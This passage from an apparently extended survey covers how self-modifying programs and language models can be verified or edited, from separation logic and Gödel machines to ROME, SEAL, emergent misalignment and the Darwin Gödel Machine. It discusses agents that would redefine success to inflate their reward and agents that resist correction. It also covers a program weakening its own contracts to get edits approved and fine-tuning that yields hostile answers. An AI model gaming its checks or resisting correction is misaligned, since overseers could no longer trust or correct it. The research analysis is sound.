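The notation *x* ↦ 0 means that the cell at *x* holds 0. A basic axiom covers the first store and involves only one cell: {*x* ↦ 0} store {*x* ↦ *y*}. With *y* ↦ 0 as *R*, the frame rule gives *x* ↦ *y* ∗ *y* ↦ 0. For the second store, *R* is *x* ↦ *y*, and the result is *x* ↦ *y* ∗ *y* ↦ *x*, which is the loop. If *x* and *y* were the same cell, the starting condition *x* ↦ 0 ∗ *y* ↦ 0 would be false, because one cell cannot be in both parts of a divided memory.

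The proof would be the same length even if the program had a million other cells, since *R* could describe all of them at once. McCarthy's law for assignments had the same advantage, but it assumed that variables were independent. Here the proof has to establish independence, which is written as ∗.

This requirement would have exposed one of EURISKO's dangerous edits, which replaced APPEND with NCONC. NCONC alters its first list in place, so its precondition has to include that list's cells. If another part of the program relies on the same list, the facts it depends on describe those same cells and cannot be part of *R*. The proof fails at that point, which shows the programmer that the two pieces of code share a list.

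The frame rule also prevents a false conclusion about the scheduler. The statement "*pick* chooses A" depends on the text of both *pick* and *score*. An edit to *score* changes cells that the statement is about, so the rule cannot be used to conclude that the statement still holds after the edit. It can be used to conclude, correctly, that the text of *pick* is unchanged.

### Code as part of memory

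Most program logics keep the code outside the memory they describe. In {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, *C* is a fixed text, and neither *P* nor *Q* can express that *C* has changed. The National Science Foundation (2007) noted that existing verification methods assumed unchangeable code when it gave Yale University $100,000 for a year's work on programs that alter code as they run.

In *Certified Self-Modifying Code*, published that year, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped the assumption. They treated instructions as ordinary contents of memory, so a precondition could include the instructions that the program was about to run. Take von Neumann's method of adding up a table, and suppose that cell 100 holds the instruction "add the number at 500". Changing the address is then a store like any other:

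{100 ↦ add 500} *change the address* {100 ↦ add 501}

The frame rule carries over whatever is known about the other cells, including the other instructions. Cai and his colleagues attached each contract to a block of instructions together with its address, so the same cells could hold different code, under different contracts, at different times. They proved their logic sound in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and used it to verify examples that run on real processors or a simulator. These included a boot loader, which copies an operating system into memory and jumps to it, and programs that generate or encrypt their own code.

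In these examples, people knew beforehand what kinds of code would appear and wrote the contracts and proofs. A program that invents a new version of *score* would need a new proof for it.

Such proofs also depend on an accurate description of the hardware. Some processors keep copies of recently used instructions in a cache and may still run the old copy after a program overwrites an instruction. A logically valid proof that leaves out the cache can therefore reach a false conclusion about what the machine does.

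Progress since 2007 has been slow. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026), a student project, presents the first machine-checked method for proving arbitrary properties of real code that changes parts of its own instructions. The project verifies one toy program in detail and sketches a proof for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while that software is running.

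### What the callers of a procedure rely on

Contracts save the most work in large programs. To prove that *pick* is correct, a programmer uses the contract of *score* and ignores its code. If a new version of *score* meets the same contract, the proofs about *pick* and all the other callers still hold. In a program of 100 procedures, editing one this way requires one new proof and leaves the other 99 valid.

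The proof covers only what the contract specifies. If the contract for *score* requires only that it return a number, a version that rounds its result still satisfies the contract, and the proof does not cover the change in what *pick* chooses.

A stricter contract could require the new *score* to keep any two tasks in the same order as before, including ties. Since *pick* only compares scores, it would then make the same choice on every possible list. Doubling all the scores meets this contract, but rounding them creates ties, so the scheduler could reject that edit without trying any list.

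But the stricter contract also prohibits improvement. If the old scores put two tasks in the wrong order, a better version of *score* has to reverse them. To allow that, the contract would have to require that a more valuable task get a higher score, and someone would have to define value in terms a proof can use.

Even a careful contract can fail to require that the code finish. {*P*} *C* {*Q*} usually means that if *P* holds before *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* holds afterward. A version of *score* that ran forever would therefore satisfy any postcondition, and *pick* would wait for it forever. Programmers can prove separately that code finishes, and how soon, but they have to choose to do so.

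Full proofs have been worthwhile for some important systems. According to *Separation Logic*, people have used separation logic with proof assistants to verify a file system that survives crashes and the core of a commercial operating system. Facebook took a less laborious approach with Infer, which uses the same logic to look for particular kinds of bug automatically, without trying to prove that a program does everything it should. Each month, Infer has caught thousands of bugs before the code went into use.

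### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no checker can determine, for every edit, whether it preserves a program's behaviour. His theorem covers every property of what a program computes, except the trivial ones that all programs have or that none have.

The scheduler illustrates the proof. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an edit leaves the outputs of *score* unchanged. For any program *a* and input *i*, we could edit *score* so that it first runs *a* on *i*, throws away the result, and then computes the old score. If *a* stops on *i*, the new *score* gives the same answers as the old one, only later; otherwise it gives none. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

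A real computer has a finite memory, so in principle one could examine all its states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, which is too many to examine in practice.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every edit, but it still allows a proof that a particular edit is safe. A self-modifying program can spend ten minutes searching for a proof and reject the edit if it finds none, or it can restrict itself to a language in which the proofs are easy, much as Soar's designers restricted the form of its rules. Both policies are safe with respect to the contract, but both reject some good edits.

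Those rejections could matter a great deal to reflective bootstrapping. If each improvement led to an average of 1.2 further ones, but the program could find proofs for only 60 percent of those, the average would fall to 0.72, which is too low for unlimited growth.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applied the same policy to a whole program. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a proof searcher, and it may rewrite any part of itself, including the searcher. Before each rewrite, it must prove a "target theorem" that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility here is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

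To make such proofs possible, the designer supplies axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and the utility function. The hardware axioms specify how the machine's internal state changes from one cycle to the next. One such axiom might be that the number marking the current instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump. Since a rewrite is itself a series of instructions, what it changes and what it leaves alone both follow from these axioms, and nobody has to list the unchanged parts for each edit. A processor has few enough kinds of instruction that a complete description is realistic. The environment is harder to describe, and Schmidhuber allows the axioms to give only a set of possibilities for it.

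The target theorem is more demanding than a contract because "leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search, and so includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. If a rewrite saved a little time but deleted the proof searcher, the machine would have to prove that the saving was worth more than everything the searcher might still discover. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its initial way of searching.

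The proofs are hard to find. Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. The Gödel machine instead tries short programs that write proofs, so it can reach a long but repetitive proof quickly. This search is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. The proofs also have to cover many cycles. A processor that carries out a billion instructions a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour, so a useful proof has to use general facts about the program instead of going through the run step by step.

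Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but argues that this should not worry us because "humans cannot do much either" without a proof. This argument seems hasty, since COMPOSER adopted helpful rules on statistical evidence alone, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced the proof with tests.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A machine that rewrites itself based on proofs has to consider that its next version will do the same. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* examines this with a simple design in which the agent has a default action. An untrusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if it is valid.

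We can see that this design does at least as well as the default, because the agent departs from the default only when it has a proof. Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor with the same design. The agent would like to repeat our reasoning:

1. The successor will either take its default action or have a proof that another action is at least as good.
2. If the successor has a proof that an action is at least as good, then it is.
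3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

Step 1 follows from the successor's code. Step 2 assumes that whatever the successor can prove is true. If both versions use the same logical theory, the agent has to trust its own theory, which a theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out. He showed that if a theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A theory that could prove this for every statement, including "0 = 1", would therefore prove that 0 = 1, and an agent using it could justify any edit.

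If the agent reasons with an ordinary theory of mathematics, it cannot complete step 2 and has to reject the successor, however harmless the change. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. It can arise even when the agent knows exactly what the edit does to every line of code, so unforeseen side effects are not the cause.

Too much trust causes a different failure. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

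One partial solution is a series of theories in which each can prove that the one below it is sound. An agent that starts with the seventh theory above the base can rewrite itself only seven times. A more promising solution is an endless ascending series in which each theory can prove that the next is sound, but only for statements of a limited form, such as "at every time step, the machine has not done a certain kind of damage". The goal of eventually pressing a button does not have this form, since no finite wait violates it. Fallenstein and Soares show that a suitable goal of maximising discounted reward can be expressed in this form, so their agent could justify any number of rewrites. The solution does not carry over to Gödel machines, and they describe finding a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

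The obstacle probably matters less for small edits. If the scheduler can prove that a new version of *pick* returns the same task as the old one on every list, it can make the edit without establishing that its future proofs will be sound, because it will act the same way with or without the edit. It has to establish this when the successor will make different decisions, and a program cannot get better at making decisions without making different ones.

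### Agents that anticipate their own edits

An agent can also judge an edit by comparing expected utilities instead of relying on proof. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which agents of this kind would damage themselves if they could install any modification at any time. The answer depends on how the agent calculates the value of the future.

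- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present way of choosing will continue whatever it installs.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and predicts what the modified version will actually do.

Suppose the scheduler earns 1 each time it chooses the best task and 0 otherwise, and it can choose correctly in at most 80 percent of runs. It multiplies the value of each later run by a further 0.9. Without any edit, its expected total is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 8. It considers two edits that take effect after the current run. One makes it always choose the wrong task. The other makes it count every run as a success, and it then chooses carelessly and is right 30 percent of the time.

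| Edit | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always choose the wrong task | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Count every run as a success | 10 | 8 | 3.5 |

The hedonistic agent prefers the edit that makes success meaningless. The ignorant agent is indifferent among all three options and might install either edit by accident. It applies the STRIPS assumption to itself, assuming that an edit leaves its own future behaviour unchanged. Only the realistic agent rejects both edits.

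Everitt and colleagues prove that if any realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns into will also choose optimally in the situations it actually reaches. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

The theorem assumes that the agent meets the first of these conditions, knowing what each modification will do to its later choices, but doesn't explain how it could. The paper names learning this as a next step. The agent is also perfect from the beginning, so it has little to gain from self-improvement apart from running faster. Its stability has drawbacks too: it would resist a correction if its designers had given it the wrong goal, and it might remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

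### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced the perfect agent with a slightly imperfect one. In their model, the expected utility of an agent's first choice, including its choice of successor, is at most a small amount *ε* below the best possible. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor of *γ* per step.

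Suppose the versions it installs are doing so badly by step *t* that they lose an amount *δ* from then on. Seen from the first step, that loss counts for only *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*δ*. The agent's overall shortfall is at most *ε*, so *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*δ* ≤ *ε*, which gives:

*δ ≤ ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>*

The loss also cannot exceed 1/(1 − *γ*), the most that any agent can earn. With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, that maximum is 10 and the limits are:

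| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

An agent that is within 0.01 of perfect at the start can therefore be worthless by step 67. Reducing *ε* to a tenth of its value delays this by only 22 steps. Giving the future more weight delays it longer; with *γ* = 0.99, the limit does not reach the maximum until step 918.

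Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to these worst cases, but they do not argue that a typical agent would. Nobody corrects the agent in their model, either. If something brought the agent back to within *ε* of the best choice at each step, as Lenat tried to do with his morning reviews of EURISKO, the loss from any step onward would never exceed *ε*.

Agents that choose perfectly from slightly wrong information do much better. If the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, its loss is at most 0.2 when *γ* = 0.9, however long it runs. The loss from inaccurate beliefs about the environment also does not grow with running time.

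This result does not extend to the frame problem, although both concern wrong predictions. In this model, the agent can be wrong about how the world responds to its actions, but it still knows exactly what each modification will do to its own choices. An agent that failed to foresee the side effects of an edit would install worse successors than it could have. That is a case of imperfect choice, in which losses can grow.

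### Machine-written proofs

Until recently, the main difficulty in proving that software meets its contract was the labour it required. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which a team in Australia verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the project took around 20 person-years. If people had to do that much work to prove each edit, a self-modifying program could rarely change itself.

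Language models now write many such proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models more than 12,000 formal contracts and asked for code and a proof that it met the contract. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, on 44 percent in a system for Rust, and on 27 percent in Lean, where the author must supply more of the steps. On an older Dafny test in which the code already exists, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

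A language model's proofs are useful even when the model is unreliable, because a small checker verifies every step. The model acts as the suggester in the arrangement that Fallenstein and Soares describe. A failed attempt wastes only computing time. The frame rule limits each new proof to the code that the edit touches.

Machine-written proofs have therefore made it much easier to verify an edit that has a precise contract. Most of the test problems were small and self-contained, though, and an edit to a procedure with many callers is harder to verify if its contract also has to change. Löb's obstacle also remains, because it limits what a theory can prove about itself however good the prover is.

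Writing the contract remains difficult. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark by Zhe Ye and colleagues, tested models on writing the contract, the code and the proof. On the first attempt, the best model wrote correct code for 61 percent of the tasks, but a contract that was both sound and complete for only 51 percent. Its proofs succeeded 3.6 percent of the time. Later models should do better on all three, but only the proof can be certified automatically without reference to the program's purpose.

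A program that writes its own contracts can also easily get more edits approved by making the contracts weaker. "*Score* returns a number" is much easier to prove than "*score* puts the most valuable task first". If the program learned from how many of its proofs succeeded, weak contracts would gain credit much as H59 did in EURISKO, even though each proof would be valid. Lenat had to stop EURISKO from editing part of its own code to prevent this kind of cheating, and a self-modifying program's contracts would probably need the same protection.

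## Language models and edits to learned weights, 2022 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its knowledge is spread over millions or billions of weights that nobody wrote or labelled, so no line of code records, for example, that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Contracts are written for procedures with known jobs, and the model's knowledge is not divided into such procedures. This might help with the frame problem, because nobody has to write frame axioms or rules of relevance, but it might also make the problem worse, because nobody has specified what changing a given weight will do.

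### The route to the library

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turned the relevance problem into a written task. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are happening, including an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, late trains, and mimosa blooming in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near a café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

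Oka gave the task to 13 models, five times each, with no worked examples. GPT-4o graded the answers on six qualities, such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the new facts, for a maximum of 60 points.

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained to follow instructions | 27.8 |
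| Llama 3.2 3B, without that training | 5.4 |

The other six, all small, averaged between 0 and 19. Newer models have since replaced the leaders.

These scores are rough. GPT-4o was the only grader and also graded its own answers, although it was not given the models' names. The prompt includes no map, so there is no correct route and the grade depends on how sensible the explanation sounds. The two Llama models are the same size, which suggests that many low scores came from failing to follow the instructions, not from misjudging relevance.

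Late trains don't matter for a walk to the library, but they do once the visitor wants to catch a train. The best models took account of this change, which Dennett's first robot could not have done. Fodor's argument, though, was about finding the relevant facts among everything one believes, and this prompt supplies only ten. Ten facts make only 120 sets of three. Even R2D1's method of labelling every fact in turn would work here, and the prompt comes close to specifying that method.

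The models did use some knowledge that was not on the list, for example that one should keep away from a building about to fall down. They can do this without checking their beliefs one at a time. Each word of the prompt passes through the network in a fixed number of steps, and what the model learned in training affects the result wherever the weights respond to the prompt. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of irrelevant facts the model has learned. That removes R2D1's difficulty, but it does not guarantee that the decisive fact will have any effect. A harder test would leave that fact out of the prompt, among the millions of things the model has learned, and give no hint that it matters.

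*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models have their own "prediction frame problem" because they are limited to their original training data and cannot take in new symbols as people begin to use them. Oka's second task is partial evidence against this. In it, ChatGPT o3 received a description of a "kluben", an invented object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and had to write a story about it, among other things. It averaged 56.6 out of 60. But the model has the new word only while it is in the prompt. To keep the word, the system must either store it outside the model, as agents with fixed weights do, or change the weights.

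### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to change one fact at a time. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle, then again with noise added to the name, which usually makes the answer wrong. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state from the clean run. Across 1,000 such sentences, restoring states in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name, was surprisingly effective at recovering the right answer.

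Part of each layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix *W*. Meng and colleagues treated *W* as a memory in which a key *k*, standing for the subject, retrieves a value *v*, standing for what the model knows about it, so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. Their method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Average the layer's inputs over several short texts ending in "Space Needle" to get the key *k\**.
2. Search for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
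3. Find the new matrix *Ŵ* that satisfies *Ŵk\** = *v\** and disturbs the values of the other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

*Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

Here *C* is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which components of the keys tend to be large together. It shifts the change towards directions in which other keys usually have small components.

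The side effect on any other subject follows from this formula. If its key is *k*, the layer's output for it changes by

*r(v\* − Wk\*)*, where *r = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\**.

*r* measures how far the two keys overlap. When it is zero, the edit leaves the output for the other subject unchanged, just as an assignment leaves every other variable unchanged under McCarthy's law. When it is 0.1, the output for the other subject shifts by a tenth as much as the output for the Space Needle. A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand keys with no overlap, and a model stores facts about far more subjects. Most edits must therefore slightly shift the outputs for many other subjects. Whether a slight shift changes an answer depends on the later layers and on how close the competing answers were, much as rounding mattered to the scheduler only when two scores were close.

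The formula covers one layer, so Meng and colleagues measured the effect on the whole model. They compiled 21,919 false statements for editors to insert and checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer, whether it still did when they reworded the prompt, and whether "neighbours" survived. The neighbours of the Space Needle would be other things in Seattle, which should stay there. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

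| | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning means further training on new examples, here on the single new statement. It taught the model the new fact, but the model then gave wrong answers for about half the neighbours it had previously got right.

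An older test had missed this kind of damage because it checked one unrelated fact per edit, drawn from a large pool, and such facts are seldom close enough to the edited one to be affected. The score was 24.2 percent before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after it, whichever method made the edit. One of the new examples changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After another editing method, MEND, made this change, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in medicine, while ROME left Millikan's field unchanged.

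ROME's edits can also change too little. The model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### A new sibling for Prince

An edit should not leave everything else unchanged when the new fact implies others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether edited models also reflect the implied facts. Logicians call such a ripple effect a ramification. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores below are for MEMIT, a successor to ROME, on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of edits.

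| Question after the edit | Should the answer change? | Correct for questions of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes | 29.0% |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes | 35.3% |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes (Prince founded it) | 39.1% |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes (the same person) | 97.6% |
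| Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | No (Tyka Nelson) | 73.3% |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 39.1% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model could supply the necessary facts before the edit. The last row is therefore the most worrying. After an edit to one fact about a person, the model could no longer give most of the unaffected facts about that person that it could give before. This is compatible with ROME's good score on neighbours, because that test concerned other subjects and required only that the model prefer the true answer to one false one.

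Edits were harder to get right for famous subjects, which have more facts connected to them. When ROME was used to edit the larger model GPT-J, accuracy on logical implications was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for famous ones. Larger models generally did better.

The best method put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. The model then derived the consequences as it answered. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME. EURISKO had similarly computed inherited values only on demand.

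To write the questions, Cohen and colleagues had to decide which facts an edit should change. For each of 54 relations, such as "mother", they listed by hand the relations that depend on it, including "sibling" and "aunt", and wrote a logical rule for each. Thielscher's method needed the same kind of information about which fluents influence which. Cohen and colleagues did not test distant facts, such as whether moving the capital of France changes the population of Poland, and wrote that it was unclear how to decide automatically what an edit should affect. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses such rules in the editor itself to update the facts that an edit implies.

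The problem persists in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with 100 edits. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 always kept the other correct answers to the edited question (Tyka Nelson, in the example), but got only 41 to 65 percent of the subject's unrelated facts right. Between 18 and 99 of the edits took effect, depending on the set-up, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking models.

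Deleting knowledge has side effects too. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. All eight also lowered its accuracy on nearby topics, with smaller losses on topics less related in meaning. For instance, removing virology might harm what the model knows about allergies. The pattern was nearly the same in four models, so it seems to depend more on the deletion method than on the model.

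### A model that writes its own training data

People chose all of these edits. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, which comes closer to self-modification because the model writes the material used to update its weights. The model reads a passage, lists some of its implications, and trains on that list. It is then tested on questions about the passage without seeing it.

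To teach the model to write useful lists, Zweiger and colleagues had it write five for each of 50 passages. They trained a separate copy of the model on each list, kept the list whose copy answered questions best, and trained the model to write more lists like it. They did this twice. On new passages, accuracy was 32.7 percent with no training and 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. It rose to 39.7 percent with lists the model wrote before it was taught, and to 47.0 percent with lists it wrote afterward. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, led to slightly lower accuracy, at 46.3 percent.

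SEAL tries each edit and measures the result instead of predicting it. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 trials took about six hours on two high-end processors. The reward depended only on questions about the new passage, so an edit that erased older knowledge could still receive the full reward. When Zweiger and colleagues made a series of updates and retested every earlier passage after each one, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse.

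SEAL collapsed over a longer series, when Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran its procedure on 100 passages in a row. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* compares that procedure with their own method, in which the model chooses which of its layers to update.

| Method | Correct just after each update | Correct after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.70% | 1.30% |
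| Choosing layers | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| Choosing layers, with a penalty for forgetting | 35.40% | 20.46% |

Wang and colleagues may have tuned the rival method less carefully than their own. Their own result is discouraging, because even with the penalty, the model answered fewer questions about the passages than it would have without studying them. Always updating the last ten layers kept almost as much (20.10 percent), so most of the benefit seems to have come from confining the changes to a few places.

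Training a language model on new facts can make it forget old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when the old and new facts are about different subjects. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four sets of 500 facts, one after another. The sentences all followed the same template, but no person or thing appeared in more than one set. After learning the three later sets, the model retained 31 percent of its original recall of the first.

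One remedy is to check each edit for forgetting before accepting it. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that rejects or scales down edits that cause too much forgetting. Another remedy is to keep training the model on old tasks. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a copy of the model from before the update writes questions and answers on selected old tasks, which are added to the new training data. This reduced the losses and kept the gains, but the same experiments showed that overall accuracy can hide forgetting, because gains on one task can offset losses on another.

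Rewording questions can also reveal a loss that the original wording does not. *ForgetBench* (2026) tested models through long series of edits. AlphaEdit was the editing method that best preserved the answers to old questions, but models edited with it were much less accurate when those questions were reworded. A program that checked itself only with its stored questions would have missed the loss.

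### Insecure code and answers to other questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow update could do more than make a model forget things it used to do. It could also change how the model behaved on subjects unrelated to the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the experiment. Betley's team fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes, then asked it questions that were not about code. The model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the better guide to how common the effect was, because the eight questions were chosen to show it.

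The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was identical in both cases, so reading it could not have shown how far the effects of training would spread. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the kind of author who would write them.

Training on other subjects also produces the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. The widely used set of risky financial advice came without a matching set of good advice (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026). A matched set does exist for medical advice, with 7,049 examples each of good and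 bad advice.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* proposes an explanation and tests it on one model. Before any fine-tuning, a few directions in the model's internal activity already represented the sort of character it was playing. Blocking those directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any training on bad data, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. If the explanation is right, the update was local in the sense that it altered a small part of the model, but that part influences answers on every subject, like a comparison routine that a hundred procedures call.

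*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and that the measured rates change when a different judge scores the same answers.

### Choosing what to measure

Comparing a model's files before and after an update shows which weights changed, but not which facts or habits changed with them. In STRIPS, each action had a delete list of the facts it would make false, though the list could be wrong. Nobody can write such a list for a weight update without questioning the model before and after the change. The frame rule of separation logic doesn't help either, because it requires facts that depend on separate parts of memory, and a model's facts share the same weights.

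It is impossible to test everything an edit might affect, so researchers have to guess where the damage will be. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) do this using the model's internal states. They run each of 11,427 facts part of the way through the network, record the state in one middle layer, and compare the states in pairs. The more alike two states are, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other. This similarity is close to the overlap *r* in ROME's formula, and measuring it requires no trial edit.

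In tests on three models with five editing methods, the similarity scores ranked disturbances by size well, with correlations from about 0.70 to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Baser and colleagues had selected pairs that covered the full range of disturbance sizes, which tends to raise such correlations. The map also links facts that a person would not. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was closely tied to 1,257 others, and in one large cluster 87.9 percent of the links joined facts about different subjects.

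This is a kind of dependency graph, built by measurement, and a program could use it to find which facts to recheck after an edit. It covers only the facts that somebody put into the collection. Predictions of broad changes in behaviour are weaker. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, but they could make this prediction only for questions they already had.

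Betley and colleagues found the misalignment because they thought to ask a model trained on insecure code about subjects other than code. A model that updates its own weights would need to choose such questions itself. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that SEAL could write its own test questions for each passage it reads, so people would not have to supply them. But questions based on a passage of insecure code would most likely be about code, so they could miss this kind of misalignment.

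## Agents that edit their own code and instructions, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each rewrite, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof. It edits only its harness (the code and prompts around the language model), not the model's weights, so people can read and undo every change. Agents of this kind also leave records that researchers can use to count what each edit fixed and broke.

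### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits repaired

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the program's public logs. The program keeps an archive of its earlier versions and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A version with score *s* (between 0 and 1) and *c* children so far has a chance proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*s* − 0.5)</sup>), divided by 1 + *c*. Among childless versions, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth.
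2. It usually draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the record of that failure and proposes a general improvement.
3. A coding agent, which in the main run is the parent itself, changes the parent's code to produce a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well.

The best version in the main run solved 50 percent of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. In a comparison run without an archive, each working child replaced its parent regardless of its score. That run started at 20 percent and never exceeded 23.3 percent in 80 rounds.

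If the record of a failure guides the edit, the edit should repair that failure more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. The random draw in step 2 makes this a fair comparison. Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, while 16.4 would be expected to do so by chance. With a sample this size, a real advantage of 8 percentage points would have shown up about 89 percent of the time.

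The edits may still have been useful. An edit that helps equally with every failure has no special effect on the one that prompted it, and the reasoning model had instructions to propose general improvements. For example, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The agent that wrote the new code also saw only the proposal, not the failure.

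A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points. These figures exclude the 51 percent of attempts that did not produce a working agent.

He then simulated the run with edits whose average effect was zero. Some edits still helped by luck, the better versions had more children, and the children inherited the gains. The median best score across simulations was 51 percent, almost the same as in the real run. The simulation shows that a program can improve a good deal without predicting what its edits will do, provided it keeps the good results and can go back to earlier versions. It doesn't prove that selection alone produced the real gains, because it used the spread of effects measured in the real run.

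### One line that every answer depended on

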